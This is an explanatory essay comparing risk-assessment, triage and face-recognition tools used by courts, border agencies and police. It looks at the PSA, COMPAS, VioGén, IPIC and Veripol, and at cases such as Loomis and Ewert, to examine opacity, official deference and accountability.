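# Opacity, human deference and unclear responsibility in government decision-support tools: comparing courts, border agencies and police

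## How decision-support tools work in courts, border agencies and police forces

Government decision-support tools are computer programs whose output, such as a score or a match, informs a decision that an official formally makes. Judges in the United States see risk scores before they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Canadian visa officers receive applications that software has sorted, and detectives in several countries search photograph databases with face-recognition software. The programs range from short questionnaires that assign fixed points to each answer to neural networks. With few exceptions, a judge, caseworker or police officer signs the decision, and it is legally that person's decision.

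Critics in many countries make the same three complaints about these tools. The first is opacity: a defendant, a court or even the agency itself cannot find out whether a tool was used, how it works, or why it gave its output. The second is deference: an official follows the output in a case they would have decided differently without it. The third is unclear accountability: when a decision turns out to be wrong, nobody has to explain it to a body that can question their conduct, judge it and impose consequences. How far these complaints hold, and whether each problem makes the others worse, depends a good deal on what the tool produces and who set it up.

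### Four kinds of output

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something. American pretrial tools estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely he is to attack her again.

A recommendation names a course of action. The Risk Classification Assessment of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, produces a recommendation about custody. Recommendations are often made by applying a set of rules to a risk score, and the rules can matter as much as the score.

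Triage sorts undecided cases into streams that differ in speed or level of scrutiny. Until 2020, the UK Home Office used a streaming tool that marked visa applications green, amber or red. The colour affected how closely an officer examined an application, but did not itself grant or refuse it.

Identity matching is meant to identify people rather than predict what they will do. Face-recognition software converts a photograph into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for stored photographs, and calculates a similarity value for each pair. Above a threshold that people choose, the program reports a match or shows a ranked list of candidates. The typical error also differs from that of a prediction, because a wrong match can direct the police to someone with no connection to the case.

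### One case from arrest to hearing

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest tool to follow from start to finish because its formula is public. Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built it for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures) and finished it in 2013, according to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019). Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah adopted it statewide, and many counties elsewhere use it.

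In New Jersey the process begins when a judge or other judicial officer issues a complaint-warrant. The defendant then goes to a county jail for up to 48 hours. The New Jersey Attorney General (2016) explained that pretrial services staff can use this time to prepare a recommendation for the court. Staff look up the defendant's age, current charge, convictions and missed court dates, without needing an interview, and enter the answers into a program that adds up the points. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research issues the guides for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and trains its users. Its *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) strictly prohibits calculation by hand, to avoid human error. Some software, such as the *PSA Scoring App*, also applies the local rules that link scores to release conditions and prepares the report.

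The judge then hears the prosecution and the defence and decides. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, say the first review of the record, charges and other factors usually takes a few minutes per case, and offer this as a reason for having a tool. It is equally a reason to ask how much independent thought judges give the tool's output, but answering that question about deference requires separate evidence.

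### A defendant scored on paper

The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar.

Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for theft. He already has another charge pending and one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanor, and he missed one hearing last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points for failure to appear:

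| Question | Points available | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Was another charge pending at the time of arrest? | No 0, yes 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction? | No 0, yes 1 | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years? | None 0, one 2, two or more 4 | 2 |
| A missed hearing more than two years ago? | No 0, yes 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 4 |

A second table converts the total into the score the judge sees. The bottom row, from the Stanford factsheet, gives the share of people at each score who failed to appear in court, based on the data the researchers used to build the scale.

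| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Failed to appear | 10% | 15% | 20% | 31% | 35% | 40% |

So the man scores 4, and people with that score missed court a little under a third of the time. On the new-arrest scale, he gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed hearing. Those 5 points also convert to a score of 4. His age adds no points, but he would get 2 more if he were 22.

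New Jersey uses a further set of rules, the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), to turn the two scores into a recommendation for the judge. The framework checks the charge against lists of serious offences and then looks up the scores in a grid. If the theft is an indictable offence and nothing else in the rules applies, the framework recommends release for a defendant with two scores of four, with the second level of monitoring, which means one telephone contact and one meeting a month.

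If he had missed two hearings in the past two years, he would have 6 points for failure to appear and a score of 5, while his new-arrest score would stay at 4. The grid would move him to the third monitoring level, with a call and a meeting every other week. One more missed hearing, from five years ago, would bring him to 7 points and a score of 6, and the recommendation would become "No Release Recommended". The judge may still depart from that recommendation and release him.

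### Where people made the choices

The developers started with about 1.5 million cases and could use about half. They needed defendants who had been free at some point before trial, because nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have come to court. They tested hundreds of factors, including employment, residence, drug use and mental health, and kept the nine that predicted best across jurisdictions. They left out factors that required an interview on statistical grounds, because these did not improve the predictions, but their preference for a tool that works everywhere over one that fits a particular county was a design choice.

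The weights also involve judgment. The researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors together change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. It produces an odds ratio for each factor. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of missing court are twice as high for people with that factor, other things equal. Lowenkamp told the Stanford group that the developers rounded the odds ratios to make scoring easier and the scale more general. The regression combines factors on a logarithmic scale, whereas the PSA adds whole numbers, so the points are an approximation that loses some precision. The conversion table loses a little more, since it gives people with 3 points and people with 4 the same score.

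The violence flag appears when the underlying violence score reaches 4. In the development data, 3.9% of people at score 3 had a new violent arrest, compared with 4.3% at score 4, so the rates on either side of the threshold differed by less than half a percentage point. At score 6, the top of the scale, the rate was 11.1%, which means that almost nine in ten people with the highest violence score had no such arrest. It may still be sensible to warn a judge about an elevated risk, but data alone cannot determine where to set the threshold, because that depends on how many people one is willing to flag wrongly in order to catch one more who will be violent. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, also argues that choosing a threshold is a normative matter, not an empirical one.

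Local officials make the last of these choices when they attach consequences to scores. In Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a team that typically includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and jail staff fills in each box of the grid. The guide leaves detention out of the grid on the ground that statutes determine who is eligible for it and the grid matters only once a judge has decided on release. New Jersey's grid, by contrast, can recommend against release, as it did for the man with 7 points. In the development data, his group missed court 40% of the time and the group just below it 35%. The scores come from the same formula everywhere, but New Jersey chose to move from fortnightly meetings to a recommendation against release between these two groups.

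### How accurate the scores are

The share of correct predictions can be a very misleading measure of a tool's performance. If 5% of defendants commit a new offence, a program that always predicts "no offence" is right 95% of the time but useless. Researchers therefore mostly report the area under the curve (AUC). For a tool that predicts missed court dates, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court received a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with a tie counting as half. A coin flip would achieve 0.5, and a perfect tool 1.

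*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six American pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUC values ran from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if each pair contains one defendant who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the tools gave the first defendant the higher risk score in 64 to 73 of every 100 pairs. The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* describes a convention that rates values from 0.64 to 0.70 as "good" and values of 0.71 or above as "excellent". These labels may seem generous to an outsider, since a tool at 0.71 still ranks 29 pairs in 100 incorrectly.

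Results for a single scale in a single place can be weaker. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) gives a range of 0.55 to 0.68 for the PSA's scales. In Kentucky, all three scales scored above 0.64 on more than 168,000 cases. In Harris County, Texas, the failure-to-appear scale scored 0.55, close to chance, on more than 60,000 cases. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advised the county to limit its use of the failure-to-appear scores in decisions about services. A court that adopts a published scale therefore cannot assume it will be as accurate locally as it was in published studies.

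AUC also measures only the order of the scores, so a tool could rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk. A tool is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual outcomes, so that about 10% of the people assigned a 10% risk fail. Few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. And because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, it does not show whether the threshold a court uses is a good one.

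People who agree on these numbers still disagree about how to interpret them. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group that had promoted pretrial tools, reversed its position in 2020 and called for their abolition, describing the predictions as very weak guesses drawn from an unequal system. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that judges have to estimate risk in any case, so the tools should be compared with a judge's unaided guess, not with perfection. They cite decades of research in which statistical prediction beat human judgment. That comparison seems right, but it is harder to make in a real courtroom, where the judge sees things that no database records and no one knows how people kept in jail would have behaved if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether tools predict better than judges, and add that even a tool that does may not improve judges'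 decisions.

### Mostly simple formulas

Most risk tools now used in criminal justice appear to rest on older statistical methods, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude, although public discussion tends to call all decision-support tools artificial intelligence. The maker of COMPAS, a commercial tool, discloses little about its formula, but outside reconstructions suggest it is close to a weighted sum. The only clear real-world use of advanced machine learning that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in this field was at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, which used a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

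Machine learning may add little to predictions based on criminal records. It helps most when the data are rich and the patterns irregular, as in images or sound, whereas a criminal record can be reduced to a few variables such as age and number of convictions. Face recognition is the main exception among the tools compared here, since current products depend on neural networks. With the other tools, when a defendant cannot find out how a score was produced, the reason is often something other than complex mathematics.

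### The main cases

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, and IPIC for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases.

| Tool | Country | Agency | Output | Who formally decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | United States | State and county courts, corrections departments | Risk scores for reoffending | Judge or parole board |
| PSA | United States | Courts and pretrial services | Two risk scores and a violence flag | Judge |
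| VioGén | Spain | National and other police forces, under the Interior Ministry | Risk level for renewed violence | Police officer for police protection, judge for court orders |
| Risk Classification Assessment | United States | ICE | Custody recommendation | ICE officer or supervisor |
| IPIC | United Kingdom | Home Office | Recommendation of cases for enforcement action | Immigration official |
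| Visa streaming tool (until 2020) | United Kingdom | Home Office | Triage: green, amber or red | Visa officer |
| Visa triage | Canada | Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada | Triage by complexity | Visa officer, though the system can approve eligibility in routine cases |
| Police face recognition | United States, United Kingdom and others | Police forces | Identity match or list of candidates | Police officer who makes the stop or arrest |

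## What makes a tool opaque: complexity, secrecy and lack of notice

The same tool can be clear to one person or body and opaque to another. A defendant and a judge may both have a report showing the defendant's COMPAS score, but neither can recalculate it because they don't know the formula. The company that sells COMPAS knows the formula but would not know if a clerk had entered another man's conviction. An auditor with the formula and the records could find that error but still not know how much the score affected the judge's decision.

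The information a person needs also depends on what they want to find out. A line in a letter is enough to notify someone that an agency used a tool. To learn how the tool works, they need its factors, weights and thresholds. To learn why it gave a particular output, they also need their own data. The PSA's points are public, for example, but a defendant checking a score of 4 still needs to know which missed hearing the staff counted.

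### Four sources of opacity

A calculation may be too complicated for anyone to follow, as with a neural network, whose millions of internal values mean nothing individually. A company may keep its formula as a trade secret. A state agency may withhold the details because it believes publishing them would help people evade the law. Or the agency may never tell people it uses a tool, so they have no reason to ask about the formula. Several of these can apply to the same tool.

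Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the mathematics and scale of machine learning. Her examples include spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. For government tools, it helps to separate corporate secrecy from state secrecy because the reasons and remedies differ. Companies want to protect an investment, and an agency that buys their software can demand disclosure in the contract. When the agency itself withholds information to protect its operations, anyone who objects has to go to a regulator or a court.

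Technical illiteracy is not listed separately here because a definition of opacity tied to a particular person already covers a defendant who cannot read a table of weights that his expert witness finds easy. Burrell's three forms of opacity are reasons a system is hard to understand, so they do not cover someone who has never heard of the system. Lack of notice therefore needs its own category.

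### How much complexity explains

Critics often call COMPAS a black box, and the phrase suggests a program too advanced to explain. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), describes something much plainer. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, set out the steps from the company's documentation. Staff complete a questionnaire, and the program turns groups of answers into subscales, such as one for history of violence. It multiplies each subscale, and the person's age, by a weight and adds up the results. For violent reoffending the formula is:

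raw score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

The program then converts the raw score into a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. The company has published which variables enter each score, but not their weights. Severson's draft study for a New Mexico jail, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), still describes the weights as proprietary. COMPAS's pretrial scale has the same basic form. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) quotes a description of it as a "weighted linear combination of risk factors".

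The length of the COMPAS questionnaire makes the tool look more complicated than it is. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that a linear formula with only two features predicted nearly as well as COMPAS, which they said used 137 inputs. The company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The list of subscales in Rudin and colleagues' article supports the company, which shows that the general and violent scores each draw on 26 questionnaire items and two ages. Dressel and Farid's result does not by itself show that COMPAS is simple inside. The documentation is better evidence of that.

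Even the COMPAS documentation may be slightly wrong. Rudin and colleagues examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and looked at the people with the lowest score at each age, many of whom had no earlier criminal record. If every extra year lowered the score by the same amount, those scores would lie along a straight line, but they followed a bent one. They estimated that each year of age lowered the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. They call this a conjecture, because only the company could confirm it. If they are right, COMPAS is not strictly linear, but using three straight segments instead of one would not make it much harder to explain.

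Secrecy did more harm than mathematical complexity. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had concluded from the same county's data that Black defendants received higher scores even after it took criminal history and sex into account. Its statistical model treated the effect of age as linear, and Rudin and colleagues argue that this assumption invalidates the conclusion. Whoever is right, both teams had to guess at numbers that the company could have published on a single page. Rudin and colleagues also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether someone had mistyped the data, the program had miscalculated, or the formula was meant to produce those scores.

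The same article acknowledges a reasonable argument for trade secrets, which is that a company that spends years on research needs some way to recover the cost. Rudin and colleagues answer that simple formulas based on age and past offences predict just as well, and that academics will build them without charging the courts. The PSA is partial evidence for this, since a foundation paid for its development and the points are public. But agencies also buy COMPAS for purposes other than prediction. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the state's prisons use it to match people to treatment and training, and a free formula for predicting reoffending would not do that.

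California's prisons also compare COMPAS with a second tool, the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), to avoid relying on a single "black box". The prisons therefore seem to know little more about how COMPAS works than prisoners do. Courts have accepted the same opacity, most prominently in the 2016 Loomis case, when Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS at sentencing.

The Spanish state kept parts of VioGén, its system for estimating the risk of renewed partner violence, secret. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a form on which an officer marks items as present or not present, 39 of them in the latest version then published. A formula turns the answers into a score, giving more weight to the items that research has linked most closely to repeat violence. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in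 charge of the system, called it a "simple algorithm" but declined to disclose the exact formula or say how his team had built a newer scale for the risk of a killing. AlgorithmWatch reports no reason for either refusal. Officers may raise the risk level by hand if they see more danger, but it is hard to know when to do so without knowing how much weight the formula has already given to a threat or a weapon.

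Complexity is a real obstacle in face recognition, where a suspect with the full code would still lack a plain explanation of why two photographs received a high similarity value. It explains little of the opacity of COMPAS or VioGén. These cases show that a tool can stay closed for years even when its arithmetic would fit on a sheet of paper. They are well-known disputes rather than a random sample of government software, so they are not evidence of how often complexity is to blame in general.

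### A year of questions about IPIC

IPIC, the Home Office tool that recommends immigration cases for enforcement action, uses no machine learning. Staff write "business rules" that include or exclude cases based on set conditions, and the program returns a prioritised list of cases with a recommended next action. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Outsiders' understanding of the tool therefore depends on what the department will release.

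The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for freedom of information and data protection, describes one attempt to get information about the tool. On 18 October 2023 an unnamed requester sent the Home Office seven questions. The requester asked for the latest data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks of an organisation's use of personal data, and asked who had built the tool, which decisions it affected, what caseworkers saw on their screens, how the department tested it, how staff were trained, and what the department meant by using the data for "analytical purposes". Privacy International, a London campaign group, says in *Automating the hostile environment* that the Home Office disclosed information about how the tool works only after a year of such requests and eventually a complaint to the ICO. The dates in the notice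 fit this account.

The Home Office replied on 3 November. It said that it had developed the rules internally, that it checked a random sample of data every year, and that it did not use IPIC for visa applications, leave to remain, removal directions or immigration bail. It released the impact assessment with passages blacked out and refused to release the training materials or the information that caseworkers see. It cited section 31(1)(e) of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets a public body withhold information whose disclosure would, or would be likely to, prejudice the operation of immigration controls. An internal review arrived late, on 20 March 2024, and reached the same result.

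The requester complained to the ICO on 1 May. The ICO had to issue an information notice, a formal demand, to get the Home Office's response and a copy of the withheld text. The Home Office complied on 1 October. On the same day, it gave the requester more of the impact assessment and, for the first time, redacted user guides. The complaint therefore led to disclosure, although the requester lost the final decision.

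Privacy International and the Home Office disagreed about what the tool was for. Privacy International says the training materials refer to recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit. The Home Office maintained that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, and the Commissioner did not read the training materials as evidence of wider use. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a recommendation to review someone's bail affects whose bail an official looks at without recommending that it be refused.

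On 11 November 2024 the Commissioner upheld all the remaining redactions after reading the withheld text in full. He found that disclosure "would be likely" to help people evade immigration controls, the lower of the two standards in the Act. In weighing the public interest, he recognised the case for transparency but gave more weight to the operation of the controls. Disclosure under the Act is disclosure to everyone, so he had to decide a fairly narrow question, whether the Home Office could withhold these passages from the public. He did not have to decide whether IPIC works well or what the department should tell a person whose case the tool selects.

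The notice does state that people can ask for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. That is little help to someone who has never heard of IPIC, and Privacy International says the Home Office gave migrants no information about it. The group included this claim in a data protection complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) adds that people wearing GPS ankle tags received inconsistent and incomplete information about a second tool, which recommends whether they should keep the tag. These are one party's allegations, based partly on the Home Office's own documents.

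### Would people game the tool?

The Home Office offered two independent arguments for secrecy. The first is that people who knew what makes a case low priority could make their own cases look low priority. The second is that the criteria would reveal upcoming enforcement operations, because they show which groups of cases the department is about to take up. The requester answered that a person could manipulate the result only by knowing the factors and their weights and being able to control those factors. The strength of that answer depends on exactly what an agency would publish.

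| Information | Example | What a person could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts nobody can change | Age and past convictions in the CSRA | Nothing before the assessment |
| Conduct the state wants | Attending hearings, in the PSA | Attend, and score better |
| A person's own answers | COMPAS questions about finding work | Give a more favourable answer |
| Obstacles to enforcement | Barriers to action in an immigration case | Invent or exaggerate one |
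| Current priorities | Types of case next in line | Move away or delay |

The gaming argument is very weak for the CSRA. The tool uses age, gender and criminal record, and the program takes the record from the state justice department's files, so a prisoner who knew every weight still could not erase a conviction. With the PSA, knowing the points might improve behaviour, because a defendant who learns how much a missed hearing raises the score has one more reason to turn up.

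The argument against disclosure is stronger where the tool relies on things people say about themselves. The Home Office specifically mentioned the barriers in a person's case, and someone could claim a barrier that does not exist. But disclosure would also help people with real barriers. A migrant with a serious illness who learns that officials consider health can make sure the medical evidence is on file. An agency that fears false claims can check them, which seems better than keeping secret which claims count.

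Disclosing a tool's current settings can undermine an operation even when people cannot change the factors the tool uses. Someone who learns that officials will soon take up cases of their nationality in a particular city can leave the address on file. According to Privacy International, IPIC can filter cases by both nationality and location. This risk is a good reason to withhold the current settings during an operation, but a much weaker reason to withhold the categories of data or the kinds of action a tool can recommend, and no reason to hide the tool's existence. The Home Office told the Commissioner that caseworkers consider the same factors when they select cases by hand. If so, the department is protecting its enforcement criteria, and would presumably do so without any software.

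There is little evidence that gaming happens. The Home Office gave the Commissioner examples of the information it feared releasing, which he could not repeat without disclosing that information. But the published decision describes no one who had evaded enforcement by studying the criteria. The Act did not require an example of past evasion, because "would be likely" refers to the future.

### What outsiders found in Veripol

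Veripol, a program that Spain's National Police used to detect false reports of violent robbery, seems easy to game because it scored the words in a report. The police announced it in 2018 and claimed it was more than 90% accurate. According to *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*, by the Spanish investigative outlet Civio, the developers took 1,122 reports from 2015 (534 true and 588 false) and used regression to find words more common in one group than in the other. Words such as "lawyer", "insurance" and "barely" made a report look false, while mentions of a bus or a number plate made it look true.

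A liar who knew this could avoid mentioning insurance. But in a critical report published in September 2024, legal and mathematical researchers at the University of Valencia pointed out that a police officer writes the text, not the complainant, so Veripol was partly analysing the officer's vocabulary. They found no protocol for using the program and no information on how the police trained officers to use it. They also noted that it took no account of language differences across Spain, and that the sample was small compared with the roughly 60,000 violent robberies Spain records each year.

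The researchers objected most seriously to the developers' assumption that 57% of such reports are false, a figure they tied to the number of unsolved robberies. Suppose a program catches 90% of false reports and clears 90% of true ones. If 57% of reports are false, about 8% of the people it flags are telling the truth, but if 5% are false, that share rises to about 68%. In 2019 the police ran 49,702 reports through Veripol and concluded, with the help of other evidence, that 2,338 were false, or just under 5%. The real share may be higher, since police will not catch every lie, but it would have to be far higher to reach 57%.

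In a 2017 pilot in Málaga and Murcia, however, complainants confessed in 83.54% of the cases that Veripol marked as false. But confessions depend on how officers question people, and officers who already suspect a lie may press harder. A proper test would have needed officers who did not know how Veripol had classified each case.

Outsiders could find the basic flaws without the source code, largely because the developers had described their method in an academic article, which included a list of 110 terms in English. The Interior Ministry disclosed less. It refused Civio's February 2023 request for technical specifications, and after Spain's transparency council ruled for Civio that October, it sent links to press releases. When Civio asked for usage figures in December 2024, the ministry refused again and said that the police had stopped using Veripol on 21 October.

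The police gave up Veripol within weeks of the Valencia report, but that does not prove the report was the cause. The ministry said it was because Veripol's results were not valid in court. The EU had also published its AI Act, with stricter rules for lie-detection tools, three months earlier. By 2022, police were running only 3,762 reports a year through Veripol.

### Public registers and what they leave out

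With a public register, people could at least find out that a tool exists without a year of correspondence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, most of it open to the public. However, Article 49 puts entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure non-public section, where entries contain less information. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open that section, so a traveller or a traveller's lawyer could not use it to find out that a border agency uses a particular tool.

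A public register can fail even when the law makes no exception for prisons, as California's did. A 2023 law requires the California Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, including systems that only assist an official. The department contacted 204 agencies for its first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system. Those 198 included the corrections department, which had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

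The department's next report, in June 2026, listed six systems in use. Three belong to the corrections agency: COMPAS, the CSRA, and a system that recommends how to respond to parole violations and whether to end parole. The others detect unemployment fraud, monitor students during exams, and flag student essays that AI may have written. The department told the legislature little about why the earlier answer had been wrong. According to KPBS, the department said it had examined the agencies' responses more thoroughly and met with them.

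The California Department of Technology says it interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system, and six of them then withdrew their entries, mostly for things like traffic research and cybersecurity software. These interviews could catch only some mistakes, because each agency decides for itself whether its tools meet the legal definition, and one that wrongly answers "no" may never face a follow-up question. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, who research technology and civil rights, requested the data behind the first report and received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside every agency. They argue in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026) that such laws fail and make the tools seem a normal part of government.

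The second report gives prisoners information they can use. It says, for example, that people with a CSRA score of 5 cannot join the state's community reentry programmes and that parole staff supervise them more closely. That is more than many people learn about the tools that affect them, and it shows that registers can be useful. But the entry for COMPAS contains no weights, and a public list does not tell a particular prisoner whether a counsellor relied on a score in their case. The law also excludes the judicial branch and applies only to state agencies, so the list would omit a risk score in a California bail hearing or a face-recognition search by a city police force even if every agency answered correctly.

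## What an affected person is entitled to know

To find a mistake in their own score, a person needs more than an entry in a public register. An agency can give them four things: notice that it used a tool, the data it entered about them, the reasons for their particular output, and the formula or code behind everyone's output. These help to find different mistakes, and the code alone does not help with some of them, even though releasing it may seem the most open step.

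### Two invented defendants

Suppose a court uses a bail tool that adds points for missed hearings and changes of address, and it rates two defendants as high risk. Daniel missed one hearing last year, and a clerk wrongly added a second that another man with the same name had missed. Maria's entries are all correct, but her score depends on a factor that is unsuitable for her. The tool adds points for her four moves in a year because people who move often tend to miss court, but she moved to escape a violent partner and has never missed a hearing.

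| What the person receives | Daniel | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Knows there is a score to ask about | Knows there is a score to ask about |
| Data entered | Sees two missed hearings and knows that one is not his | Sees four moves, all correct, but not whether they counted |
| Reasons for the score | Finds the mistake if the reasons are specific | Learns that the moves raised her score and can explain them |
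| Formula or code | Finds nothing without his data | Sees how many points each move adds for everyone |

The data would be enough for Daniel, and the court could give it to him without revealing the formula. Reasons would help him only if they were detailed. He did miss one hearing, so "poor court history" might not make him suspicious, but "two missed hearings" would.

With both the data and the formula, either defendant could recalculate the score. They could then catch errors in the program's arithmetic and see whether correcting the data would change the score. If Daniel's score is still high when recalculated with one missed hearing, correcting his record will not change the category the judge sees.

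Even with the formula, Maria's lawyer could not tell whether moving house predicts missed hearings among people escaping violence. Finding out would take records of what many such defendants did, which an individual defendant rarely has. It is similarly hard to tell from the formula whether a factor stands in for race or sex. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, warned that opaque decisions make it hard for people to assess whether they have suffered discrimination. Publishing the formula would only partly solve this, because discrimination may be visible only across many cases.

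### Loomis could check the answers but not the weights

In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant had notice of his risk scores and much of the data behind them, but not the formula that produced them. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report, which gives the judge background on a defendant, included a COMPAS assessment with high scores on all three of its risk scales. The report also stated that risk scores are not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. Loomis's two consecutive sentences totaled eleven years,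 six in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, which in Wisconsin includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed the death penalty partly because of a report that the defence had not fully seen. The leading opinion in the US Supreme Court found a violation because the defendant had no chance to deny or explain the information. A Wisconsin appeal court later applied this reasoning to sentences other than death, because nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a report about himself. Loomis argued that a secret formula had the same effect, since he could see three bars on a chart but could not verify them without knowing how COMPAS had weighed his answers.

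The Wisconsin Supreme Court called the comparison with *Gardner* imperfect because Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including his 12 earlier arrests. He could check these and argue that other facts showed the scores were inaccurate. In *Gardner* the judge knew something that the defendant did not, whereas in *Loomis* neither knew the weights. The court's reasoning is a good answer to a defendant like Daniel, who only needs to see the entries, but a much weaker one to a defendant like Maria. It is hardly fairer to withhold the formula from her because the judge has not seen it either.

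Loomis also objected to any use of gender in the scores. Because the formula was secret, he and the state could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said the program treated it as a cause of crime, while the state said the program merely compared each person with a group of the same gender. The court did not settle this disagreement, but held that using gender makes the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on gender when choosing the sentence. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which would have raised the separate question of whether the state may use an accurate generalisation about men.

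His remaining argument was that a sentence must fit the individual, whereas COMPAS makes predictions about groups. The court did not grant him a new hearing, but it limited how judges may use the scores in later cases. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

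A presentence report with COMPAS scores must now carry written warnings. These must say that the maker keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. The warnings also had to say that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population and that its developers did not design it for sentencing. The warnings give a judge good reason to be cautious, but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong.

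Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

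Disclosure might not have changed Loomis's sentence. The trial judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. Such a statement is hard to test, particularly when a judge is defending a decision he has already made.

### Ewert and the duty to check a test

Two years later, in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on the use of unsuitable tests without first requiring the prisoner to prove that their results were wrong. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five psychological and statistical tests that prison authorities used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The results had affected his security classification, requests for temporary absences and recommendations about parole. Researchers had developed the tests on mostly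 non-Indigenous people, and Ewert complained that no one had confirmed that the tests worked for Indigenous prisoners.

He relied on a law that requires the Correctional Service of Canada to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this covered only gathering and recording information properly. The majority disagreed because the law covers "any information", and a test result is information about an offender in the ordinary sense of the words. The government had also defended the tests as objective, which the majority saw as all the more reason to verify them. The majority also reasoned that Parliament would not have needed to limit the duty to reasonable steps if it had wanted only good record-keeping, which is fairly easy.

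Two judges dissented on this point and read the duty as one of keeping accurate records, including records of test scores. Their reading would require a prison to correct an entry like Daniel's but not to investigate a factor like Maria's, while the majority's would require both.

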